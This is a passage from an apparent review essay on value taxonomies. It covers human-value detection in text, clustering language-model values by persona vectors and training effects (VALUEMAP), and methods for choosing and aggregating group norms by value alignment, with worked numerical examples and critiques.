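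The labels do allow a rough test of a hierarchy. If universalism is the parent of several energy values, opinions labelled with those values should often be labelled "universalism" too. The researchers measured the overlap between two labels by dividing the number of opinions with both by the number with either. For example, if 20 opinions had one label, 15 had the other and seven had both, the overlap would be 7/28, or 0.25. Universalism and self-direction each overlapped with several energy values, as parents should, but most overlaps were weak. Either the specific values do not fit well under Schwartz's, or people applied Schwartz's labels too inconsistently for the fit to show.

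### Values behind written arguments

In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (2022), Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues built a four-level taxonomy of values so that programs could detect the values behind an argument. The lowest level has 54 values, and *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) lists 20 categories in the level above. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), the three upper levels come mainly from the Schwartz Value Survey.

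Crowd workers chose one to five values for each of 5,270 arguments. The arguments came from four cultures, but all the workers had a Western background, so the labels may miss what an argument means to people elsewhere.

The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of a program's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds. Kiesel and colleagues obtained an average F1 of 0.25 and a best score of 0.81 in the first experiments. *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) reports 0.48 on the 20 categories for a combination of three models in a competition, against a baseline of 0.42. The competition used a later dataset, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.48 does not measure progress.

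A higher score on broader categories would not show that the categories are natural. If a program confuses two values in the same category, it makes two errors at the lower level, a wrong label and a missing one, but none at the upper level. Even a random grouping would hide some errors this way.

### Predicting the broad value first

A better test is whether a program detects specific values more accurately if it first decides which broad categories apply. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried this in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, using 74,231 English sentences labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. They used eight overlapping categories: Schwartz's four higher-order groups and four broader groups formed by pairing those in two ways.

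The flat classifier predicts the specific values directly. The hierarchical version adds a gate that rejects a value unless another classifier has found its broad category in the sentence. Each score below is the average F1 for the specific values within a category.

| Category | With gate | Flat classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.271 | 0.286 |
| Self-protection | 0.306 | 0.321 |
| Social focus | 0.326 | 0.330 |
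| Personal focus | 0.287 | 0.305 |
| Openness to change | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Conservation | 0.297 | 0.301 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.307 | 0.302 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.320 | 0.338 |

The flat classifier did better in seven of the eight categories, and the difference was statistically significant in four of those. But most of the differences were small, and Yeste and Rosso trained each model from only one random starting point. They advise caution about gaps below 0.01 to 0.02, so it is fair to conclude only that the gate did not help.

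This kind of gate can remove labels but not add them. Suppose a value occurs in 100 sentences, and the flat classifier finds 50 of them but also wrongly labels 100 others. Its F1 is 0.4. If the gate blocks 10 of the 50 correct labels, it must also block 40 of the 100 wrong ones to keep F1 at 0.4. That is difficult because the broad categories are hard to detect too. The best F1 was 0.58 for growth and self-protection, and 0.42 for openness and conservation.

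The researchers also tried a gate that first filters out sentences it classifies as expressing no value. On the sentences that passed, the validation score for detecting growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77. This increase came from leaving out sentences, including some that the gate had wrongly rejected. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate. Averaging several flat models was more useful and raised the score for the specific growth values from 0.286 to 0.303.

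These results count against using a hierarchy as a strict filter. A program could instead treat the broad category as evidence and let a strong signal for a specific value override it, but this study did not test that.

### Using the circle as a hint

Later in 2026, Yeste and Rosso also tested a softer use of Schwartz's theory, based on the circle instead of the broad categories. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, they spaced the 19 values evenly around a circle and used the distances between them in two ways. They repeated each test with the values in random order as a control, since any structure might help a classifier, even a false one.

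One method penalised the classifier during training for predicting values far from the correct ones in a given order. The average F1 was 0.2958 with Schwartz's order, 0.2949 with a random order and 0.2934 with no penalty. These differences are within the variation between training runs, so Schwartz's order had no clear advantage.

The other method adjusted the trained classifier's final choice of labels without retraining it. It gave a small bonus to pairs of neighbouring values and a penalty to pairs of opposing ones. For one sentence about dominance, the classifier had also predicted two values on the far side of the circle, dependability and concern for others, and the adjustment removed both. The method changed the labels of about 2.5% of the test sentences and left F1 almost the same, at 0.2943.

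The adjustment did make the labels fit Schwartz's theory better. Incoherence, where lower is better, fell from 0.563 to 0.548 with the true order but stayed at about 0.563 with a random one. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the true order matters. But they calculate incoherence from distances on Schwartz's circle, so a method that favours neighbours on that circle has a built-in advantage over one that favours random neighbours. F1, which does not depend on the circle, barely changed. However, they had chosen the settings to reduce incoherence without losing much F1, rather than to raise F1 as much as possible.

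The data also left little room for improvement, because relations between values can't help much when sentences rarely express more than one. Only about half the test sentences expressed any value, and just 12% of those expressed more than one.

Neither study refutes Schwartz's theory, which is about which priorities tend to go together in people. Someone who cares about security can easily write a sentence about it without mentioning tradition. A direct test would be to hide some of a person's survey answers and try to predict them from their answers about neighbouring values, then do the same with random groups of values of the same size.

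### Training on one value and testing the others

Liu and colleagues tested the third ground for grouping values, whether they change together when a language model is trained. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 49 of these, they trained separate copies of four base models, two Olmo and two Qwen.

They trained the copies in two ways. In direct preference optimisation, the model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the one that better serves the value. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate replies that express the value. With 49 values, four models and two methods, the comparison covers 392 trained models.

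The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which it had to choose between two actions, each favoured by a different value. There were 11,188 scenarios in total, and another language model scored how well the chosen actions served each value. If *a* is the score for a value before training and *a′* is its score after training on some other value, the shift is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

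G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose training a model on honesty raises its score for privacy from 0.6 to 0.8. The shift is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the training closed half the gap to 1. If the privacy score fell to 0.45 instead, the shift would be −0.15/0.6 = −0.25. Repeating this for every pair gives a table with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested values.

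The researchers compared several measures of similarity between values to see whether any could predict these shifts. Similarity between written descriptions barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Persona vectors worked much better. A persona vector is a model's average activations over replies that serve a value, minus its average activations over replies that oppose it. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The best methods based on activations reached a correlation of 0.45.

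A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. No similarity measure could reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas honesty training may affect privacy more than privacy training affects honesty. The researchers put the ceiling at 0.89, so much of the variation remains unexplained even allowing for this limit.

Their result is strong evidence against relying on short descriptions to predict the effects of training. Text can still be useful, since the same text-embedding model predicted these effects substantially better when they applied it to example replies instead of descriptions. What a model does when it follows a value seems to matter more for prediction than how someone defines the value.

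### Four groups from a model's activations

VALUEMAP, Liu and colleagues' method for building a taxonomy, groups values by their persona vectors. The researchers reserved the measured shifts for testing the result. They started from the 266 narrow clusters in *Values in the Wild* and computed a vector for each using a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that was not among the four they had trained. A clustering algorithm then chose four values as centres and assigned every other value to the nearest one.

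The four groups are:

- **Attunement:** healthy relationships and emotional growth
- **Rigor:** careful reasoning, objectivity and doing tasks well
- **Stewardship:** the long-term welfare of society and of third parties
- **Integrity:** professional standards, intellectual honesty and seeking the truth

Some of these resemble the top categories of *Values in the Wild*, but others cut across them. Rigor, for instance, seems to combine parts of the paper's practical and epistemic categories.

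The researchers then asked whether training models on values in the same group had similar effects. They compared VALUEMAP with *Values in the Wild* and with LitmusValues, in which a language model sorts values into 16 categories based on theories of human values. For each taxonomy, they measured whether a value's row in the table of shifts was closer to the rows of its own group than to those of other groups. The score is how many standard deviations better the taxonomy did than random groupings of the same sizes.

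| Taxonomy | Basis for grouping | Combined score | Range across the eight model and training combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALUEMAP | Model activations | 2.61 | 1.51 to 3.02 |
| LitmusValues | Categories from theories of human values | 1.62 | 0.72 to 2.12 |
| *Values in the Wild* | Similarity of text | 0.95 | 0.40 to 1.11 |

VALUEMAP had the highest score in all eight combinations, including the four with Qwen models, although its groups came from an Olmo model. In one combination it barely beat LitmusValues, by 2.15 to 2.12. *Values in the Wild* did little better than chance. If random scores follow a bell curve, about one in six random groupings would score at least as high. It was meant to organise the values Claude expressed in conversation, not to predict the effects of training, so this result does not mean it failed at its purpose.

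LitmusValues did better than the text-based taxonomy, but most of its advantage appeared with direct preference optimisation. With supervised fine-tuning, it scored below 1 for all four models. These results give only limited support to the idea that theories of human values capture something about how models learn.

The test supports grouping values by activations but offers less support for a hierarchy with several levels. VALUEMAP adds only one level above the 266 clusters, which still come from the earlier, text-based procedure. The researchers trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, so the groups may not predict the effects of training a larger model on many values together.

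They did take a step in that direction by training one of the Qwen models on 64 different sets of six values. After each training run, they inserted a reply that violated the set into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors resisted better, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between descriptions was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. This prediction used the similarities between individual values, not the four groups, so a developer who has those similarities can check a proposed set of values directly. The groups are easier to read but leave out differences between the values inside them.

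## Choosing norms for groups with different values

Members of a group can hold different values, but they usually have to live under the same norms. These norms are rules for conduct, such as tax rates, whereas van de Poel's norms are goals for a design. Researchers have used values to choose between such rules in two ways. Some record in advance which values each norm supports, and others simulate what happens when people follow the norm.

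### Selecting compatible norms from a list

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) takes the first approach. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) describes the steps in an earlier version of the method. Someone ranks the values and records which of them each candidate norm supports. The method converts the ranking into numbers called utilities, and the value support of a set of norms is the sum of the utilities its norms bring. A program then looks for the compatible set with the most value support within a budget. It also considers cost and how well the chosen norms represent the full list.

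Suppose the residents of a block of flats rank safety above privacy and privacy above convenience, and give these values utilities of 4, 2 and 1. The residents have a budget of 5.

| Candidate norm | Value supported | Utility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film everyone who enters the hall | Safety | 4 | 5 |
| Keep cameras out of shared areas | Privacy | 2 | 0 |
| Lock the front door at night | Safety | 4 | 2 |
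| Let couriers leave parcels in the hall | Convenience | 1 | 0 |

The first two norms are incompatible, and the residents can't afford both filming and locking. The filming and parcel norms together have a value support of 5. The other three norms have a value support of 7 and cost only 2, so the program selects them.

The utilities contain more information than the ranking. With these numbers, two privacy norms are worth as much as one safety norm, but the residents only said that safety comes first. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020) offers a qualitative alternative.

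Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object that this method takes the link between norm and value as given. In the table, nobody has checked whether locking the door makes the residents safer, and the labels don't record what residents mean by "safety".

### Judging norms by their outcomes

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, define a norm's alignment by its consequences. For each value, an agent has a preference between −1 and 1 for moving from one state of the world to another. A path is a sequence of such moves. The alignment of norm *n* with value *v* is the average preference per step over all the paths that can occur under the norm:

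Algn(n, v) = (sum of the agent's preferences over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

There are usually too many paths to list, so the researchers sample some at random. The result is specific to one agent, because another may have different preferences about the same steps.

Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The researchers compare playing without a tax to playing under two tax norms. A fixed tax takes a third of every gain. An incremental tax takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6, and nothing from a gain of 3. Neither tax returns any money to the players.

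Suppose one player cooperates for ten rounds, while the other cooperates in five and defects in five.

| | No tax | Fixed tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's total | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Second player's total | 75 | 50 | 35 |
| Gap as a share of the larger total | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gap in units of money | 45 | 30 | 20 |

One of the paper's formulas for equality measures how much the proportional gap in the third row falls at each step, so the sum over all steps depends only on the first and last gaps. If both players start with nothing, the alignment over ten rounds is therefore −0.060 without tax, −0.060 with the fixed tax and −0.057 with the incremental tax. The incremental tax is best only because it reduces equality least in a society that began equal. The fixed tax doesn't help because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion. When Sierra and colleagues let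 the second player choose at random and sampled 20,000 paths, the incremental tax again came first, and no tax and the fixed tax tied.

The paper also defines three other preferences under the label "equality". In the most extreme, the first player prefers whatever makes her richer, regardless of equality. If she always cooperates, this preference reverses the published order, putting no tax first, the fixed tax second and the incremental tax last. The players must start with some money for this order to hold, because the formula divides each gain by the new total, and all three would tie if the players started from zero. But someone with this preference seems to have rejected equality rather than interpreted it.

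More credible readings of equality can also conflict. Suppose bonuses under a new norm raise the untaxed totals from 30 and 75 to 60 and 120. The proportional gap falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but the gap in money grows from 45 to 60, so the norm improves equality under one reading and reduces it under the other. A program with only one formula would rate the norm as good or bad for equality without showing that the rating depended on the formula. A taxonomy with both readings under "equality" would give two scores, and the group could decide which mattered more.

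*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* calls values "inherently conflicting" only if no action can promote them together. The incremental tax reduces both gaps, so the two readings of equality are not inherently conflicting. A taxonomy would also help the group find norms that both camps can support, such as this tax.

### Searching for a tax code

Sierra and colleagues compare existing norms. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, fix only the form of the norms and use a program to search for the numbers. They simulate 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade tax. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100, and the simulation sorts the agents into five equal groups by wealth. The program chooses each group's tax rate and share of the money paid back, the chance of catching an evader (up to 50%) and the fine. The tax fund grows by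 5% before the agents get it back.

The researchers judge a tax code only by the state of society after ten rounds. They measure equality as 1 − 2 × Gini, where the Gini index is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one agent has nearly all of it. They search for tax codes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates.

The best code it found for equality taxes the five groups, from poorest to richest, at 20%, 29%, 26%, 35% and 27%. It pays them back 20%, 22%, 19%, 26% and 13% of the fund, in the same order. The table shows one round for an average member of each group, ignoring evasion.

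| Wealth group | Before | Pays | Receives | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| Second | 30 | 8.7 | 16.7 | 38.0 |
| Middle | 50 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 51.5 |
| Fourth | 70 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 65.3 |
| Richest | 90 | 24.3 | 9.9 | 75.6 |

The Gini index of these averages falls from 0.32 to 0.21, so equality rises from 0.36 to 0.58. After ten rounds of the full simulation, equality averaged 0.95.

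Montes and Sierra also use the Shapley value to measure how much each norm contributed. This value is the average improvement from introducing a norm, taken over every order in which the norms could be introduced. The tax rates contributed 0.50 to equality, compared with 0.03 for the rules on paying money back. Those payments are nearly even, so they do little to narrow the distribution.

Their other value is fairness, which they define as punishing evaders. It scores 1 if all the evaders end up in the poorest group and −1 if none do. The best code for fairness takes 72% and 66% from the two richest groups, where evaders who escape detection tend to be, and sends 42% of the fund to the middle group.

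| Tax code | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None, at the start | 0.33 | −0.60 |
| Best for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Best for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness. The first row, derived from the random starting position, suggests a milder conclusion. At the start, about two of the ten evaders are in the poorest group, which gives a fairness score of −0.60. The code for equality raises that number to between three and four. The fairness score is still negative because zero means that half the evaders are in the poorest group, not that the norms have made no difference.

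The 2022 paper also searches for a code that serves both values by maximizing the product of their two scores. The best code scored 0.66 and depends more heavily on fines, which only evaders pay.

The definition of fairness leaves out the agents who obey the law. Montes and Sierra observe that the code for fairness also impoverishes law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the original wealth range. A taxpayer who thinks fairness means that honest people shouldn't suffer for others' evasion could reasonably call this code unfair, despite its score of 0.93. In a taxonomy, "punish evasion" and "spare the honest" could be separate concepts under fairness, and the search would have to trade them off explicitly.

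A later study, *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023), applies several evolutionary algorithms to two toy tax scenarios, one with two values and one with five. It also lets different agents hold different values. Considering more values gives a fuller picture of a norm's effects, but each value can still be interpreted in several ways.

### Labels, goals and hierarchies

Only one of the main approaches represents competing readings of a value:

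| Approach | What represents a value | Concepts between the value and the test |
|---|---|---|
| Serramia and colleagues | A ranked label that someone attaches to norms | None, and no test of outcomes |
| Sierra and colleagues | Preferences between states | None |
| Montes and Sierra | A goal, written as a formula | None |
| Osman and d'Inverno | A taxonomy that ends in testable properties | One or more |

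Montes and Sierra distinguish an abstract value from its goal in a particular context. For example, equality can mean redistributing wealth in tax policy but sharing the chores at home. This is a two-level hierarchy, but each value has only one goal in a given context, so it can't represent two taxpayers with different ideas of equality. Osman and d'Inverno's alignment score could guide the same kind of search, with several properties in place of the single formula. The search would still require the importance of each property, which the members of a group may not agree on.

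### From the utilitarian to the egalitarian compromise

Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed in 2022 to combine individual value systems by ℓp-regression, which finds the compromise closest to everyone's position. The parameter *p* determines what "closest" means and, as Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues explain in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), represents an ethical principle. For a single importance, the compromise is the number *x* that minimises

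Σ |x − xᵢ|ᵖ

where xᵢ is the importance that member *i* gives the value. With *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance from the members' positions, which is the utilitarian end. As *p* grows, large distances count for more. At infinity, which is the egalitarian end, only the largest distance matters.

Suppose five members give privacy importances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Principle | *p* | Group's importance | Total distance | Largest distance |
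|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Egalitarian | ∞ | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The utilitarian result is the median, so the dissenter has little effect on it. The egalitarian result is halfway between the two extremes, so the dissenter has as much influence on it as the other four members combined. It also rewards exaggeration. If the dissenter claimed to oppose privacy completely, at −1, the egalitarian result would fall to −0.05, while the median would stay at 0.8.

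Under both principles, a member's loss is her distance from the compromise, regardless of how the compromise affects the group's choice of norm. But a small change in importance might switch the group to a norm she hates, and a large one might not affect the choice at all.

### Combining importances before moving up the taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno suggest using this method on the property nodes before their algorithm fills in the concepts above. Sierra and colleagues point out that combining across people and then across values can give a different result from doing the reverse, so the order of these two steps matters. Both orders give the same result if every step takes an ordinary average, but ℓp-regression usually doesn't take one.

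Suppose fairness has only two readings, each with one property beneath it, and three members disagree about them.

| | Give and take | Equal division of work | Fairness, as the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second member | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third member | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median of the column | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the group gives each property an importance of 0, so fairness also gets 0. Combining the members' importances for fairness directly would have given 0.5. Two of the three members care about fairness, but they care about different readings of it, so the collective taxonomy shows the group as indifferent. With *p* = 2, both methods give fairness an importance of about 0.33.

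Averaging avoids this problem but loses other information. Suppose Marta and Laia both give fairness an importance of 0.4. Marta's 0.4 is the average of 0.8 for give and take and 0 for equal division of work, while Laia's importances for the two properties are reversed. To choose between three norms, each scores them by a weighted sum of the two properties.

| Norm | Give and take | Equal division | Marta | Laia | Group |
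|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who owe help can't ask for more | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Volunteers take turns | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A program that compared only the label "fairness" would find complete agreement. It would then apply whichever interpretation of fairness its programmer had chosen, and one of the women would get a norm she barely values. Combining the properties avoids this by giving each one an importance of 0.4 for the group.

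But the group's scores are then tied, and its taxonomy is the same as that of two people who both care moderately about both readings. Those two would be happy with any of the three norms, whereas Marta and Laia would each strongly object to one. Only the mixture treats Marta and Laia equally, and the group would have to look at their individual scores to discover this.

### Several agreements instead of one

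Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues doubt that a single compromise can represent people who disagree strongly, so their method sorts people into groups, each with its own agreement. A person's value system consists of a set of weights and a decision matrix, which records how well she thinks each option serves each value. The matrix grounds her values in judgements about outcomes.

In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. Each rates both options from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. The first friend gives the private car 7 and car sharing 1 on every value, and the fourth does the reverse. Averaging these two friends' ratings gives 4 everywhere, so no weighting of the values could make the pair prefer either option, although both friends have strong preferences.

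Each person also has two confidence bounds, which limit how far she will compromise on the matrix and on the weights. The method works as follows:

1. Each person starts from her own value system and links to everyone whose matrix and weights are both close enough to hers for both people's bounds.
2. She moves a little towards the people she is linked to and a little back towards her starting position. The pull back weakens over time.
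3. She drops links to anyone who is now too far away and adds links to anyone who has come within range.
4. The steps repeat until everyone in a linked group shares one value system.

No central server has to hold everyone's data, which the researchers regard as an advantage in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The pull towards a person's original rating is stronger for values she considers important. The second friend rates the private car 3 for safety and gives safety a weight of 0.6, while the fourth rates it 1 and gives safety a weight of 0.4. If the two were in the same group, their agreed rating would be about 2.4 instead of the midpoint, 2. Whoever cares more about a value has more say in what it means. This seems reasonable for a disagreement about taste, but caring about safety doesn't make someone a better judge of which car is safe.

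The confidence bounds also protect people less than the definition requires. An agreement is supposed to be within every member's bounds, but the published update rule only compares people's current positions with each other. For example, five people might start at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on some scale, each willing to move 0.3. Everyone is within 0.3 of her neighbours, so the whole group can converge on 0.5, and the two people at the ends will have moved further than they were willing to. Checking the final agreement against each person's starting position would catch this.

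### Results from Dutch citizens and European countries

The researchers tested the method on two datasets. One contained the value systems that earlier researchers had estimated for 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. It covered five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination, and six policies. The other came from the 2017 European Values Study, with each of 36 countries as one agent. Its values were religiosity and permissiveness, and the questions were about divorce and same-sex parents.

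The confidence bounds are set from the distances between the agents' value systems. If a bound is set at the lower quartile, for example, a quarter of all pairs of agents have value systems closer together than the bound.

| Confidence bound | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not run |

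Tighter bounds produced agreements closer to people's value systems. Among the Dutch participants, the utilitarian version of ℓp-regression left some people very far from the single agreement. The egalitarian version avoided the worst losses on the decision matrix, but most people did better with the new method. The researchers preferred the median bound because its eight groups fitted people's value systems almost as well as the 45 groups did. With that bound, the countries split into a mainly western group and a mainly eastern one that also included Italy and Portugal.

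Some of the improvement is automatic, because several agreements almost always fit a divided population better than one, and 876 separate groups would fit perfectly. To show that the groups are meaningful, the researchers would need to use them to predict choices that were not used to form them. They also didn't ask people how far they would compromise, so the number of groups reflects the researchers' choice of bound as much as people's attitudes.

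Another weakness of the country data is that the study counted everyone who said religion was unimportant to them as valuing permissiveness, although some of them may not be permissive.

Separate agreements also don't settle which norm everyone should follow. One of the eight Dutch groups ranked the policy of becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider first among the six, and another ranked it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if the groups live apart, but did not test whether the groups do. If the groups live in the same areas, the municipality still needs a vote or a compromise.

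Any agreement may also be temporary. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as being in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values. This equilibrium can be lost as people join, leave and change their minds, so the paper proposes restoring it by both refining the norms and influencing the members' values. The second method needs safeguards, because an operator could otherwise persuade critics to accept a bad norm and then declare it aligned.

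### Merging taxonomies with different nodes or links

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone uses the same values and options. Osman and d'Inverno likewise assume one general taxonomy for all communities. They list aggregating taxonomies as an open challenge and suggest negotiation, argumentation and voting as possible approaches.

Missing nodes are easier to handle than inconsistent names. Suppose two members give equal division of work an importance of 0.8, and a third has never considered it. The average is 0.53 if the program counts her importance as 0, and 0.8 if it leaves her out. Osman and d'Inverno's definition distinguishes an undefined importance from 0, so a program could detect that hers is undefined and ask her. It would also have to detect when two members have used different names for one concept, or the same name for two concepts.

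Links are harder to merge, even when everyone has the same nodes. Suppose three members disagree about how to order three concepts from most general to most specific, and the group keeps every link that at least two of them accept.

| Member | Links from the more general concept to the more specific one |
|---|---|
| First | Fairness → equality, equality → respect |
| Second | Equality → respect, respect → fairness |
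| Third | Respect → fairness, fairness → equality |

Each member's links are consistent, and each of the three distinct links has two supporters. But together the three links form a loop, which a taxonomy can't contain. The group would have to drop a link, and it can't use the votes to choose which one because all three have equal support.

Methods built for other purposes could help with parts of the task. Liscio and colleagues' annotators combined their lists by discussing the most similar pairs of values, and the same approach would help match nodes. Van der Weide and colleagues' agents can argue about a single link, such as whether a central location makes a house more fun. Kim and colleagues connected several theories of value through shared concepts without forcing them into one hierarchy. None of these methods calculates how important each concept in a merged taxonomy should be to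 the group.

A group can also choose a norm without merging its members' taxonomies. Each member scores the candidate norms with her own taxonomy, and the group combines the scores. Sierra and colleagues' framework allows this because it can combine members' overall preferences without requiring them to agree first on what each value means. Marta and Laia could then choose the mixture because its lowest score is 0.40, while the lowest score of each alternative is 0.08.

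This is probably the most practical option at present, but it requires scores that are comparable between people. A member whose properties are easy to satisfy will give every norm a high score, so a rule that protects the lowest scorer will tend to ignore her. If a new member asked why the norm was there, the group would also have no shared account of fairness to offer.
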